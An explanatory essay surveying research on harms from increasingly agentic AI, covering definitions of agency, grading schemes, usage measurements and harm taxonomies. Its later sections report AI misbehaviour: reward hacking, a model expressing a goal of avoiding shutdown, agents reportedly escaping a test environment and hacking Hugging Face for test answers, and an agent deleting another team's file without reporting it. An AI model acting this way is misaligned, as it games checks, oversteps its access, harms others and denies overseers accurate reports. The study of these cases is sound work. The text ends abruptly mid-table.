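# Research on the harms of increasingly agentic AI systems

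## What is this research, and why did its authors try to anticipate harms?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world in pursuit of a goal, with little human intervention and few instructions on how to reach it. Today it usually consists of a language model plus software that lets the model use tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and keep a memory between steps. A chat-based model only answers in text and leaves any action to a person. Since 2023, several academic papers have treated this difference as one of degree, which they call agency, and have argued that more agency brings harms that earlier research on algorithms did not cover.

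*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) illustrates increasing agency with the task of compiling a literature review, a survey of published research on a subject. With a search engine, the user types queries, clicks on results, reads papers, looks through bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A chat-based model saves some of this work because it can sketch the field or suggest search terms, but the user still has to find the papers. A more agentic system needs only the topic. It searches the internet for related work and returns a compiled document, which WebGPT, a language model with a browser, could already do to some extent. The user no longer needs to specify which papers are relevant, but also no longer can, and much of the paper's later argument builds on that second point.

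The example soon stopped being hypothetical. In the case studies of *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents completed large literature reviews without manual intervention, along with the experiments that followed. The quality of such reviews is still disputed. In *DeepSurvey*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that domain experts preferred one system's output to human-written surveys 83.3% of the time for overall quality. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), however, human drafts outscored those of two other specialised systems on all five dimensions of the test. Some researchers delegate only part of the job. In *Research with AI Agents* (2026), an agent searched, organised and summarised the literature, but the researchers read every work they cited and made the choice of what to cite themselves, which the user in the 2023 example does not.

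Agency changes how AI systems cause harm. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, uses hacking as an example. A chatbot often does harm when a user deploys malicious code that it wrote, while an agent can break into a website directly.

### Three papers and a borrowed word

The 2023 paper has 22 authors, many of them at the University of Cambridge or at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. It appeared at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Chicago. Three of the 22 (Alan Chan, Nitarshan Rajkumar and David Krueger) published a second paper at the same conference a year later, with nine new co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) deals with what societies would need to know about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. It also condenses the earlier account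 into a single definition of agency as the degree to which an AI system acts directly in the world towards long-range goals, with little human intervention or specification of how to do so.

The third paper, *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), is by Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind. It proposes grading each system on four separate dimensions so that regulators can fit the rules to the system. The paper first circulated as a preprint in April 2025. *Nature* published a version with the same four dimensions and worked examples as a perspective article in August 2026, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026). Gabriel's employer builds agents, and Kasirzadeh did part of the research as visiting faculty at Alphabet, Google's parent company. The paper nevertheless calls full autonomy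 an undesirable goal for any system whose reach and capabilities are not tightly limited.

None of the three papers makes any claim about whether AI systems are conscious or have moral status, although in philosophy the word "agency" often implies intentions, beliefs or feelings. Chan and colleagues rule the subject out in their introduction. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not require an agent to have humanlike mental states; they point out that a robot can navigate a room and do complicated work there without holding beliefs about the room that resemble a person's. The papers' use of the word is closer to that of principal-agent theory in economics, in which a principal (the person or group on whose behalf the work is done) delegates a task to an agent who has different information and incentives, without telling the agent how to do it. Chan and colleagues treat humans as the principals and algorithmic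 systems as the agents.

### From automated decisions to agents

The 2023 authors wrote for researchers in fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE), who study how computing systems treat people and who is responsible for the results. Much of FATE researchers' earlier work concerned automated decision-making, the use of algorithms to make decisions or carry out policies without human intervention. They had studied it in health care, courts, public services and online recommendations, and had documented harms that often fell hardest on already disadvantaged groups. Audits were one of their main tools, and some had prompted designers to fix their systems.

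An audit usually comes late, however, because it needs a deployed system to examine. FATE researchers had therefore begun to call for anticipating harms as well as reacting to them, and Chan and colleagues say their paper continues that effort. They acknowledge that many harms of automated decision-making also apply to agents, but they claim two differences. First, people give an agent a task without saying how to do it, which earlier work did not particularly emphasize. Second, the systems they have in mind make decisions in open-ended settings, over long periods, without anyone intervening.

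Chan and colleagues use the first difference to answer a view they found in the accountability literature, that developers fully control what their systems do. One review they quote defines algorithms as "basically instructions fed to a computer". That description fits a payroll program much better than a trained model. The developer of a trained model supplies a learning procedure and an objective, and the model's method for any particular task comes out of the training. Chan and colleagues also distinguish this from bugs, since a system can work as designed and reach its goal in a way nobody foresaw.

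The second difference is probably best read as a shift of emphasis, which is roughly how the authors describe it. They explain that FATE researchers had not concentrated on such systems because the systems had not yet been widely deployed to the public. Yet the same paper reports that Meta, YouTube and Spotify were already running recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards to pursue a goal over many steps. Those recommenders fall somewhere between the old subject and the new one.

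### Why they expected more agentic systems

A large part of the 2023 paper gives five reasons to expect that people will build and deploy agents, since anticipating the harms of agents would otherwise be a waste of effort.

The first incentive to build more agentic systems is money. A less agentic system needs more human intervention by definition, and human time is expensive. A system left free to choose its own method may also find a better one, because it searches a larger space of solutions. The authors cite move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's match against the champion Lee Sedol, which looked confusing but was part of a winning performance. Literature reviews are a more everyday example. *LitReview Arena* gives agentic models an average rating of about 1478 for the structure of the finished paper, compared with about 1260 for plain language models and 1880 for human drafts. A buyer would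 notice the gap between the two kinds of model, though agency may not account for all of it, because the averages cover different systems.

In military competition, by contrast, a country may want agents mainly because its rivals could get them. Human decision-making is slow, so a force that relies on it may look vulnerable beside one that does not. Chan and colleagues fear that one military's deployment of agents could upset a balance of power and push others to deploy their own unsafely, as happened with earlier weapons. They cite Britain's defence AI strategy, which treated AI as a field of "geostrategic competition" and set up no oversight specifically for agentic systems.

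Curiosity and prestige, as well as profit and security, motivate the development of increasingly agentic AI. Researchers build careers on striking results, companies use them to recruit, and states use them to display their capabilities. The authors quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet" even though he believed that political systems would use AI to terrorise people.

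Regulation did little to restrain these motives. When the authors wrote, the European Union's draft AI Act sorted systems into risk tiers by the data they used and the setting they were used in, and Britain planned to regulate applications sector by sector. Neither covered the development of agentic systems, and the authors saw no clear prospect of regulation soon.

The last of their five reasons is that agency may emerge from general improvements in capability, without anyone intending it. Developers train language models to predict text, yet large models turned out to be much better at reasoning through a problem in sequence when a user added the words "let's think step-by-step", and sequential reasoning is useful for any long task. This reason is the most interesting of the five but perhaps the least needed to explain what followed, since companies went on to build agents deliberately.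 Kasirzadeh and Gabriel list Salesforce's ambition to deploy a billion agents by the end of 2025, and Anthropic's release of a Claude model that could read screenshots, move a cursor and click. Still, such products depend on the kind of general abilities the 2023 authors had in mind.

Chan and colleagues expected that training larger models on more data with more computing power would produce appreciably more agentic systems, even without a technical breakthrough. They did not claim that systems far more agentic than those already in development would arrive soon. They considered the objection that AI products often do not work, which should put customers off, but argued that hype and investment would outweigh the failures, as they had in earlier cycles of deployment. A year later, Chan and colleagues wrote that agents still sometimes struggled with simple tasks, and they repeated most of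 their reasons for expecting improvement.

They were right about development and deployment. Of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, 24 were released or received major agentic updates during 2024 and 2025, and more than twice as many papers mentioned AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. Regulation stayed weak, at least in the United States. Görgen (2026) notes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the commitment AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026 gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions.

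### Does the word "agent" let people off the hook?

Several scholars object to calling any software an agent. Leufer (2020), whom Chan and colleagues cite, treats AI agency as a myth that hides the people behind a system, including the often exploited workers whose labour makes it possible. If "the agent" is blamed for damage, a company can deny its own responsibility.

Chan and colleagues agree with nearly all of this but draw the opposite conclusion. They treat agency and responsibility as separate, so attributing agency to a machine does not make humans any less responsible. They compare this to employment, where courts can hold an employer liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, without denying that the employee acted. They add that refusing to use the word "agency" for software has its own drawback, because people who think software cannot have agency will not recognise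 when they are giving up their own.

The comparison shows that responsibility can stay with a principal whose agent acts independently, but it is less useful for deciding which principal is responsible. An employee normally has one employer, whereas a deployed AI agent may involve one company that trained the model, another that built the tools and planning routines around it, a deployer that offers it to the public, and a user who set the goal. Negligent hiring also depends on what the employer ought to have known, and part of the 2023 paper's argument is that the behaviour of these systems is hard to foresee. The authors partly address this by asking for more than individual accountability, because economic incentives and a company culture of pushing forward shape what any single developer does.

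In a survey the paper cites about fictional AI robots, respondents tended to hold the developers morally responsible rather than the machines. Fictional robots are a weak basis for predicting how people will react to a real loss. Wording also remains a concern. Staufer and colleagues use terms like "pursue" and "choose" throughout, but warn in a footnote that these may mislead readers into seeing human-like intentions.

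### Does forecasting agents make them inevitable?

The other objection is that the forecasting is what critics call techno-determinism, the belief that technology develops along a fixed course and determines how society changes. If more agentic systems are inevitable, their builders are not responsible for them and lawmakers have no reason to try to stop them. Techno-determinism can also make every harm look like a technical fault, which draws attention away from the institutions that chose to deploy the system.

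Chan and colleagues accept that both dangers are real. They reply that a person can campaign to ban some uses of agentic AI while studying how to reduce the damage in case the ban fails. They also say that ceding decisions to such systems is not inevitable and would result from collective human choices. The five reasons fit this reading, because each of the first four describes a pressure that people could change by law or by agreement.

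Later work supports their reasoning that foreseeing a technology does not commit anyone to accepting it. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) set out the foreseeable benefits and risks of fully autonomous agents and concluded that nobody should build them, especially not systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They preferred semi-autonomous systems that leave some control with people.

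The effect on readers is harder to judge. A paper that explains at length why companies and armies will want agents may encourage some of them to hurry. Chan and colleagues concede that work on reducing harm can arguably make agents seem more inevitable or increase the incentive to deploy them. They believe thoughtful framing can do much to avoid this, but offer no evidence on how companies or governments respond to such warnings.

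## What does it mean to say that agency comes in degrees?

Academic fields disagree about what agency is, so in 2023 Chan and colleagues treated it as a matter of degree instead of drawing a line between agents and other software. They listed four characteristics and proposed that a system with more of them has more agency, particularly when they occur together. Booking a holiday, a task their 2024 paper mentions for language models with tools, can illustrate these characteristics.

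*Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it. A user who gives only a destination and a budget leaves more for the system to decide than one who picks the flights. *Directness of impact* is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world with no person in between, for example by buying tickets instead of listing them. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which the system acts as if its designers had built or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective, such as the lowest total price. *Long-term planning* is the degree to which the system's designers built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, as when the choice of flight limits the choice of hotel, or to make predictions far ahead.

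The phrase "in combination" matters. A climate model predicts decades ahead, which would count as long-term planning under this definition, but it takes no action, and few people would call it an agent.

Chan and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy, which they define, following robotics, as the ability to work without a human operator for a long time. Many factory robots can do this, but Chan and colleagues conclude that they "are autonomous but do not have agency", because they stay within the factory and affect only the product they are making. That conclusion seems sensible, but it does not quite follow from their four characteristics of agency. A welding robot acts on a car body with nobody in between, so its impact is direct. Underspecification would be a better reason to rate its agency low, since an engineer has usually programmed each movement. Their stated reason, how far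 a system's effects reach, is not one of the four characteristics. They also say that the robots have no agency at all, although they had set out to avoid all-or-nothing judgments.

A system's agency can change while the model inside it stays the same. Chan and colleagues (2024) use "scaffolding" to mean the prompts, memory, tools and planning routines that developers build around a model so that it can pursue goals. AutoGPT, an early example, gives a language model a broad goal and has it repeatedly produce reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action.

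### Four dimensions, graded from 0 to 5

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions of AI agents that computer scientists published between 1995 and 2024, and found autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity in all of them. They added generality because of its place in debates about advanced AI, although they concede that not every definition mentions it.

Autonomy in their scheme is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the ability to perceive and change an environment, weighted by how much that environment matters to human life. Goal complexity depends on how many steps, subgoals and trade-offs the agent can handle, and generality depends on the range of roles and tasks in which it works well. Each dimension has six levels. The autonomy scale is adapted from the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for self-driving cars.

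| Dimension | Level 0 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts only as the principal dictates | Does most tasks independently but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Does all tasks without oversight or control |
| Efficacy | Can only observe | Has, for example, a limited effect on the physical world | Has something close to full control of a physical environment |
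| Goal complexity | Has no goal | Breaks a complex goal into subgoals and pursues them fairly directly | Also generates its own goals and interprets vague ones |
| Generality | Can do no task | Works across domains that need different cognitive abilities | Can do every human cognitive task |

These dimensions only partly overlap with the 2023 characteristics. Generality has no counterpart in the earlier list, and a system can rate high on goal-directedness but low on goal complexity. AlphaGo, for example, has very high goal-directedness and low goal complexity because it pursues a single measurable objective, the probability of winning at Go.

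Efficacy is the only dimension with two ingredients. One is the agent's impact within its environment, which ranges from observation only, through constrained and intermediate, to comprehensive. The other is the kind of environment. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and someone can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, it handles tangible objects without human help. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the two in a matrix:

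| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constrained | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Apart from the row of zeros, every grade is the sum of a score for impact and a score for environment. Constrained impact scores 1, intermediate 2 and comprehensive 3, while a simulated environment scores 0, a mediated one 1 and a physical one 2. The paper does not present this as a formula, but the grades fit it exactly. One step up in impact therefore raises the grade as much as one step towards the physical world.

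They offer no argument for equal weights. They call the grades heuristics, say the environments' weights may need adjusting for particular uses, and suggest adding factors such as speed or reversibility. Multiplication would be at least as natural as addition. If the environments counted for 1, 2 and 3 and the impact levels for 0 to 3, the zeros would need no special rule. An agent with intermediate impact through people would then score 4 and one with constrained impact in the physical world would score 3, whereas the published matrix gives both the same grade. The choice between adding and multiplying matters if regulators attach duties to the grades, as the authors hope.

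### Which of two systems is more agentic?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel refer to a system's four grades together as its agentic profile. In 2025 they published four illustrative profiles of familiar systems, including two language models that are now long out of date.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
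| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo gets a 3 for autonomy because it chooses and plays its moves without oversight, although people start and end the games and deal with technical problems. Its efficacy is only 1 because it can affect only the result of a game. ChatGPT-3.5 needs a person to begin each task and check the answer, and it influences the world only through what its readers think and do. Claude with tools can carry out long sequences of actions and coordinate several objectives. The Waymo car can only drive. It drives itself, though it may request remote help in unusual cases, and it balances safety against speed and comfort. Its mistakes on the road may be impossible to undo.

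Suppose one system is more agentic than another if it scores at least as high on all four dimensions and higher on at least one. Claude with tools is then more agentic than both ChatGPT-3.5 and AlphaGo, and the Waymo car is more agentic than AlphaGo. The other three pairs cannot be ranked this way. The car scores higher than both language models on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, and AlphaGo scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy but lower on the other three dimensions.

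Adding up the grades would rank the car first at 14, followed by Claude at 13, ChatGPT-3.5 at 10 and AlphaGo at 7. But these totals are meaningful only if a level of generality is worth as much as a level of autonomy, and nobody has given a reason to think so. There is often no single answer to which system is more agentic, so it is usually better to ask which dimension matters for the problem. For road accidents that is probably efficacy, and for the replacement of human workers it may be generality.

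### Problems with the grades

The biggest gap in the scheme is its treatment of software agents, which are now the most common kind. An agent that deletes a company's live database does not fit any of the three types of environment, which are simulated, mediated and physical. The database is not a simulation, and the agent neither works through human intermediaries, which is how Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define "mediated", nor handles tangible objects. Their own example of high efficacy, a financial system that independently executes trades worth millions of dollars, has no clear place in the matrix for the same reason. They give Claude a 3 because it acts "primarily via a mediated environment" but can also affect the world more directly through calls to other software. If Claude's impact is intermediate, counting live software as physical would raise its score to 4.

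The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues avoids this difficulty because it explicitly includes online platforms in the real world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could do the same without changing their reasoning. They distinguish environments by whether changes persist, whether they can be reversed, and how they affect others. A bank's payment system is much closer to a road than to a game by those criteria.

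Goal complexity has a different problem. In footnotes, the paper tries to base its levels on computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. It likens level 1 to problems in the class P, which a computer can solve reasonably fast, and both level 3 and level 4 to NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be very slow to find. The theory therefore does not separate levels 3 and 4, except that the paper expects level 4 to need more computing resources. For level 5 it mentions undecidable problems, which no program can solve in every case, so solving them cannot be a literal requirement. It is also unclear how the theory would apply to one of the paper's examples of a complex goal, finding a suitable life partner.

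The verbal definitions also leave room for doubt. Level 3 requires an agent to break a complex goal into subgoals. ChatGPT-3.5 receives that grade, yet the same paper describes it as lacking the reasoning needed to split up sufficiently complex requests. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) objects that the generality scale depends on which tasks an agent has mastered but never defines mastery. It suggests borrowing criteria from behavioural research, which usually defines mastery by a level of accuracy and how often the learner reaches it.

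Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scale describes what a system *can* do independently, but the system's users may allow it to do much less. Staufer and colleagues required at least intermediate autonomy for a place in their index of agents, and equated this with level 2 on a five-level scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025). That scale grades the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Lassiter and Bent report that Feng, McDonald and Zhang see autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. The two scales can diverge when, for example, a strong model has to wait for its user to approve each action with a click. It may still be able to do most tasks independently, which would put it at Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3.

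### Proposed measures

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest some possible measures, but acknowledge that choosing and validating measures for each dimension will still take a lot of work. For now, a grade is a judgment by whoever assigns it.

They suggest measuring the impact part of efficacy with empowerment, a quantity from information theory that captures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses. If an agent has four buttons and each reliably produces a different visible result, its empowerment is two bits, enough to distinguish four outcomes, but if all four produce the same result, it is zero. They put empowerment on a scale from 0 to 1 and divide the scale into thirds for constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) adapts the idea to text and describes a way to estimate empowerment from records of what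 an agent did, averaged over the situations it met.

Empowerment is a limited measure of potential harm because it does not account for how much an outcome matters. A game-playing program with hundreds of distinct moves can have more empowerment than a controller with a single switch, even if that switch cuts off a city's electricity. So any measure of efficacy would still need a separate judgment about the environment.

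The most developed candidate measure of goal complexity is the length of the tasks an agent can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes its method for measuring this in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Its researchers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to that time. From the curve, they find the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

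The method's numerical estimates are least certain for the strongest agents. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the others. For Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, the upper end of the confidence interval was still 2.3 times the central estimate. Task length is also an imperfect measure of complexity, because a long task can be repetitive and a short one can involve a difficult trade-off.

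Researchers disagree about what to measure when they assess autonomy. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) uses an agent's success rate at each level of task complexity, which makes autonomy largely a matter of competence. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a framework for supply chains, instead records how people, agents and other software interact on each task and adds up the results for an agent or a whole system. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores the code that runs an agent, without running the agent. This is cheaper and safer than a live test, but it shows only what supervision is possible, not whether users supervise the agent in practice, since they may ignore its alerts.

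### A rival scheme

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (Boddy and Joseph, 2025) argues that most tests of agents, including tests of task length, confuse agency with intelligence. It proposes three dimensions of agency. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and decision patterns across tasks. Independent operation is how far it can proceed without continuous human oversight, by making reasonable assumptions instead of repeatedly asking. Goal persistence is how steadily it pursues a goal despite obstacles, changing its strategy when the first attempt fails.

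Boddy and Joseph would measure these dimensions inside the model. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers. Earlier researchers trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age or education from those numbers, and could change the assumptions by shifting the numbers in the right direction. Boddy and Joseph want to do the same for agency, with a slider from −1 to 1 for each dimension. A probe would measure the current level, and a controller would adjust the model's internal state until the measurement matched the slider. They argue that this would be harder for a deceptive model to defeat than a check of its outputs.

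Nobody had shown that the sliders work when the proposal was published, and the proposal states that they need empirical validation. The sliders are also less separate from intelligence than the proposal suggests. Making reasonable assumptions from context takes competence, and so does finding a new strategy after a failure. A weak model might score low on persistence only because it cannot find another strategy.

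The main difference from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme is that Boddy and Joseph's has no measure of efficacy. A model would get the same three scores in a sandbox as in the control room of a power station. Boddy and Joseph deal with this after the scoring, by proposing stricter limits on agency in sensitive settings. That keeps the measurement simple, but little can be inferred from the scores alone about how much damage an agent could do. Their most useful addition is preference rigidity, which is whether a system will hold on to its own way of doing things when a user wants something else. Neither of the other schemes measures this, and it matters a good deal to anyone trying to correct the system.

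### Measurements of agents in use

The most detailed figures on deployed agents come from Anthropic, which can analyse how customers use Claude. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) covers both sessions of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and single actions by customers' own agents. In Claude Code, the researchers timed how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

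The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that better models were not the only cause and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. It compares its figures with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is only suggestive, because METR's figure is the time a human would need and Anthropic's is the time the agent ran. Running time is also a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes sooner without being less independent.

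People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, although they may also have been attempting harder tasks.

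Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 actions taken by customers' own agents for autonomy and risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. The two ratings often diverged. Automated cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. About 73% of the actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is best read as an upper limit, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Some of the actions, including the trades, may have been simulated.

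A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes closer to measuring underspecification. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do) and execution (how to do it), and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. This is close to Chan and colleagues' 2023 description of people specifying a task but not how to solve it.

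Claude also did more work per instruction for experts, taking about twelve actions per prompt from users the classifier rated as experts at the task and about five from those it rated as novices. The gap persisted when the researchers compared similar kinds of work. This supports the point in Anthropic's February study that autonomy is a property of a deployment rather than of a model, and it makes giving a product a single fixed grade hard to defend. The study left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity and which probably includes much of Claude's least supervised work.

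## Which harms are said to come with more agency, and are they new?

In 2023, Chan and colleagues expected four groups of harm from more agentic systems: delayed harms that spread through a society, loss of collective control, concentration of power, and harms not yet identified. In 2024, Chan and colleagues listed malicious use, overreliance, delayed and diffuse impacts, risks from interacting agents, and risks from agents that create other agents. The lists overlap a good deal, and most of the entries depend on an agent's ability to act without a person carrying out or approving each step. A person who has to act on a chat-based model's advice may notice a mistake before it does any damage. An agent can take several consequential actions in a row before anyone looks, and it can do things its user would not know how to do.

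### What can go wrong without a person in between

Both lists include harms that appear late and are hard to see in any single case. Each decision may be too trivial for anyone to examine, while thousands of similar decisions add up to something hard to undo. Long-term goals delay the harms further, and widespread use makes them more diffuse. The 2023 paper describes another mechanism, in systems that plan ahead. A recommender that learns to maximise a person's viewing over many months has an incentive to change that person's tastes, since someone who is easier to please will watch more later. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed on many of social media's suspected harms, such as political polarisation.

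Overreliance is a loss of control at the individual level. As people hand more legal or financial work to agents, human professionals may become slow and expensive by comparison, and users will often lack the knowledge to notice a malfunction. Even users who notice may be unable to stop the agent without causing other systems to fail or falling behind a competitor. A society can reach the same position through many separate decisions to delegate, each too small to worry the organisation that makes it. The 2023 paper also describes a problem of legitimacy, drawing on the philosopher Seth Lazar. People who govern themselves need to know why their institutions decide as they do, and an explanation of one decision reveals little about a plan that runs for years.

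Agentic systems could concentrate power in large industrial laboratories, which can best afford the scale of computing that makes systems more agentic. Such systems could take over tasks that earlier software could not do, such as running a business. In 2024, Chan and colleagues added that agents might subtly favour their developers' interests, as large platforms favour their own products. The prediction that power will concentrate in companies is hard to reconcile with the fear that humans will lose power altogether, because a company gains control through an agent only to the extent that it can steer the agent. Both could still happen in different parts of an economy.

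Malicious use, interaction and sub-agents have their own entries only in the 2024 list. Untrained attackers have usually needed skilled help, but an agent as capable as a human scientist could plan and run the development of a dangerous chemical for them. Agents that react to each other can enter feedback loops, as trading algorithms did in the 2010 flash crash, a sudden collapse and recovery of US share prices. Agents built on the same model may also share its faults. If an agent starts copies of itself to divide up a task, each copy can malfunction or come under attack, and stopping the damage may require finding them all. In 2024 there was no method for telling when an agent had created another.

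### A hiring agent and a chatbot

In the 2024 paper's example of delayed harm, a company gives an agent the goal of continually finding and hiring the people who will contribute most in the long term. The agent may screen résumés, conduct interviews, make the final decision and later analyse how the new employees perform. A recruiter could instead take advice from a chatbot built on the same model, and in both cases the model might underrate people who took time off to raise children.

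The bias is the same in both cases, and so is the injury to each person who unfairly loses a job, but the agent will probably harm more people. If the model would wrongly reject 100 good applicants in a year, and a recruiter who rereads the applications catches 30 of the chatbot's mistakes, 70 people lose out with the chatbot and 100 with the agent. But people often rely too much on automated systems, and if the recruiter accepts every recommendation, the chatbot does as much harm as the agent.

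One problem does seem to arise only with the agent. It both chooses the employees and assesses their work, so a mistaken idea of what makes a good employee can affect both judgments, and the company's records will then appear to confirm that the agent hired well. With the chatbot, managers would normally assess the staff and could find out that the advice was poor. Chan and colleagues expect biases in such an agent to become entrenched, and think the worst effects may be visible only to someone who compares hiring across many companies.

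### Three meanings of "new"

A harm can be new because it has a new mechanism, happens on a larger scale, or is of a kind that nobody has suffered before. Unfair rejection is an old kind of harm, but the hiring agent's assessment of its own choices is a new mechanism for it, and the extra rejections increase its scale.

The 2024 paper says that agents may worsen existing risks and introduce new ones, but it does not sort its list into these two groups. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue mainly that agents raise new questions for governance, such as when a model with added tools or memory has changed so much that it needs a new assessment. Agents could raise such questions even if every harm were familiar. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, likewise refer to "fresh questions" about safety and responsibility. In one of their examples, a lawyer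 asks an AI assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, and the assistant fails to recognize that only the in-house team should see the brief, a mistake that a careless human assistant could also make.

A sceptic can find much of the opposing case in the 2023 paper, which describes itself as a continuation of research on automated decision-making. Its example of a harm that builds up from small decisions is a single rent-setting algorithm that, on the evidence it cites, "might have" contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. Setting rents is a narrow task, and the example doesn't depend on open-ended action or an unforeseen method. Disputes over responsibility can also arise without much agency. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discounted bereavement fare, and in 2024 a tribunal held the airline to the promise. Gabriel and colleagues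 use the case to show what companies risk by handing tasks to agents, although the chatbot only answered a question.

The sceptic is largely right that the kinds of harm are not new, but the old remedies may not work. An auditor of a rent-setting algorithm can focus on its one output, the rent. An agent told to raise a building's income might also put off repairs or change where it advertises vacant flats, and the auditor would have to think of those possibilities before checking for them. This difficulty comes from underspecification, which the 2023 paper emphasized.

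### Can a difference of degree produce a new kind of harm?

Even if agency is a matter of degree, more of it could lead to new kinds of harm, and one way is by crossing thresholds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe "phase shifts" when developers add tools, reasoning or memory to a model, and sharp rises in efficacy when a company builds an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users.

A small improvement in an agent's reliability can take it past the threshold at which people stop supervising it. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, any error ruins it, and errors are independent. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task in about 37% of attempts, while one that is right 99.9% of the time completes it in about 90%. People would have to supervise the first agent, but many would leave the second alone. Nobody would then catch its mistakes, even if they were the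 same kinds that a supervised agent could make.

A threshold is more convincing for malicious use, because a person who could not follow expert advice might succeed with an agent that does the work. Even then, a chemical attack is a familiar kind of harm. Thresholds can explain why harms increase suddenly or reach people in new ways, but they give little reason to expect entirely new kinds of harm.

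### What single agents have done

Chan and colleagues (2023) based their fourth category, unidentified harms, on reward hacking and instrumental goals. Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated measure of success in a way that defeats its purpose. In their example, a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners drove in circles collecting points and never finished the race. An instrumental goal is one that is useful for reaching other goals, as making money is. They cited a study in which more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth or avoiding being switched off. They warned against overstating this evidence, since expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

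Agents have since acted on such goals. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. This was reward hacking, and access to another company's systems was an instrumental goal. The access served one narrow purpose, so the incident is not evidence of a general drive for power. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents.

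Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, ran 20 models as agents in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) and calculated the share of runs in which each model cheated. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

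| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
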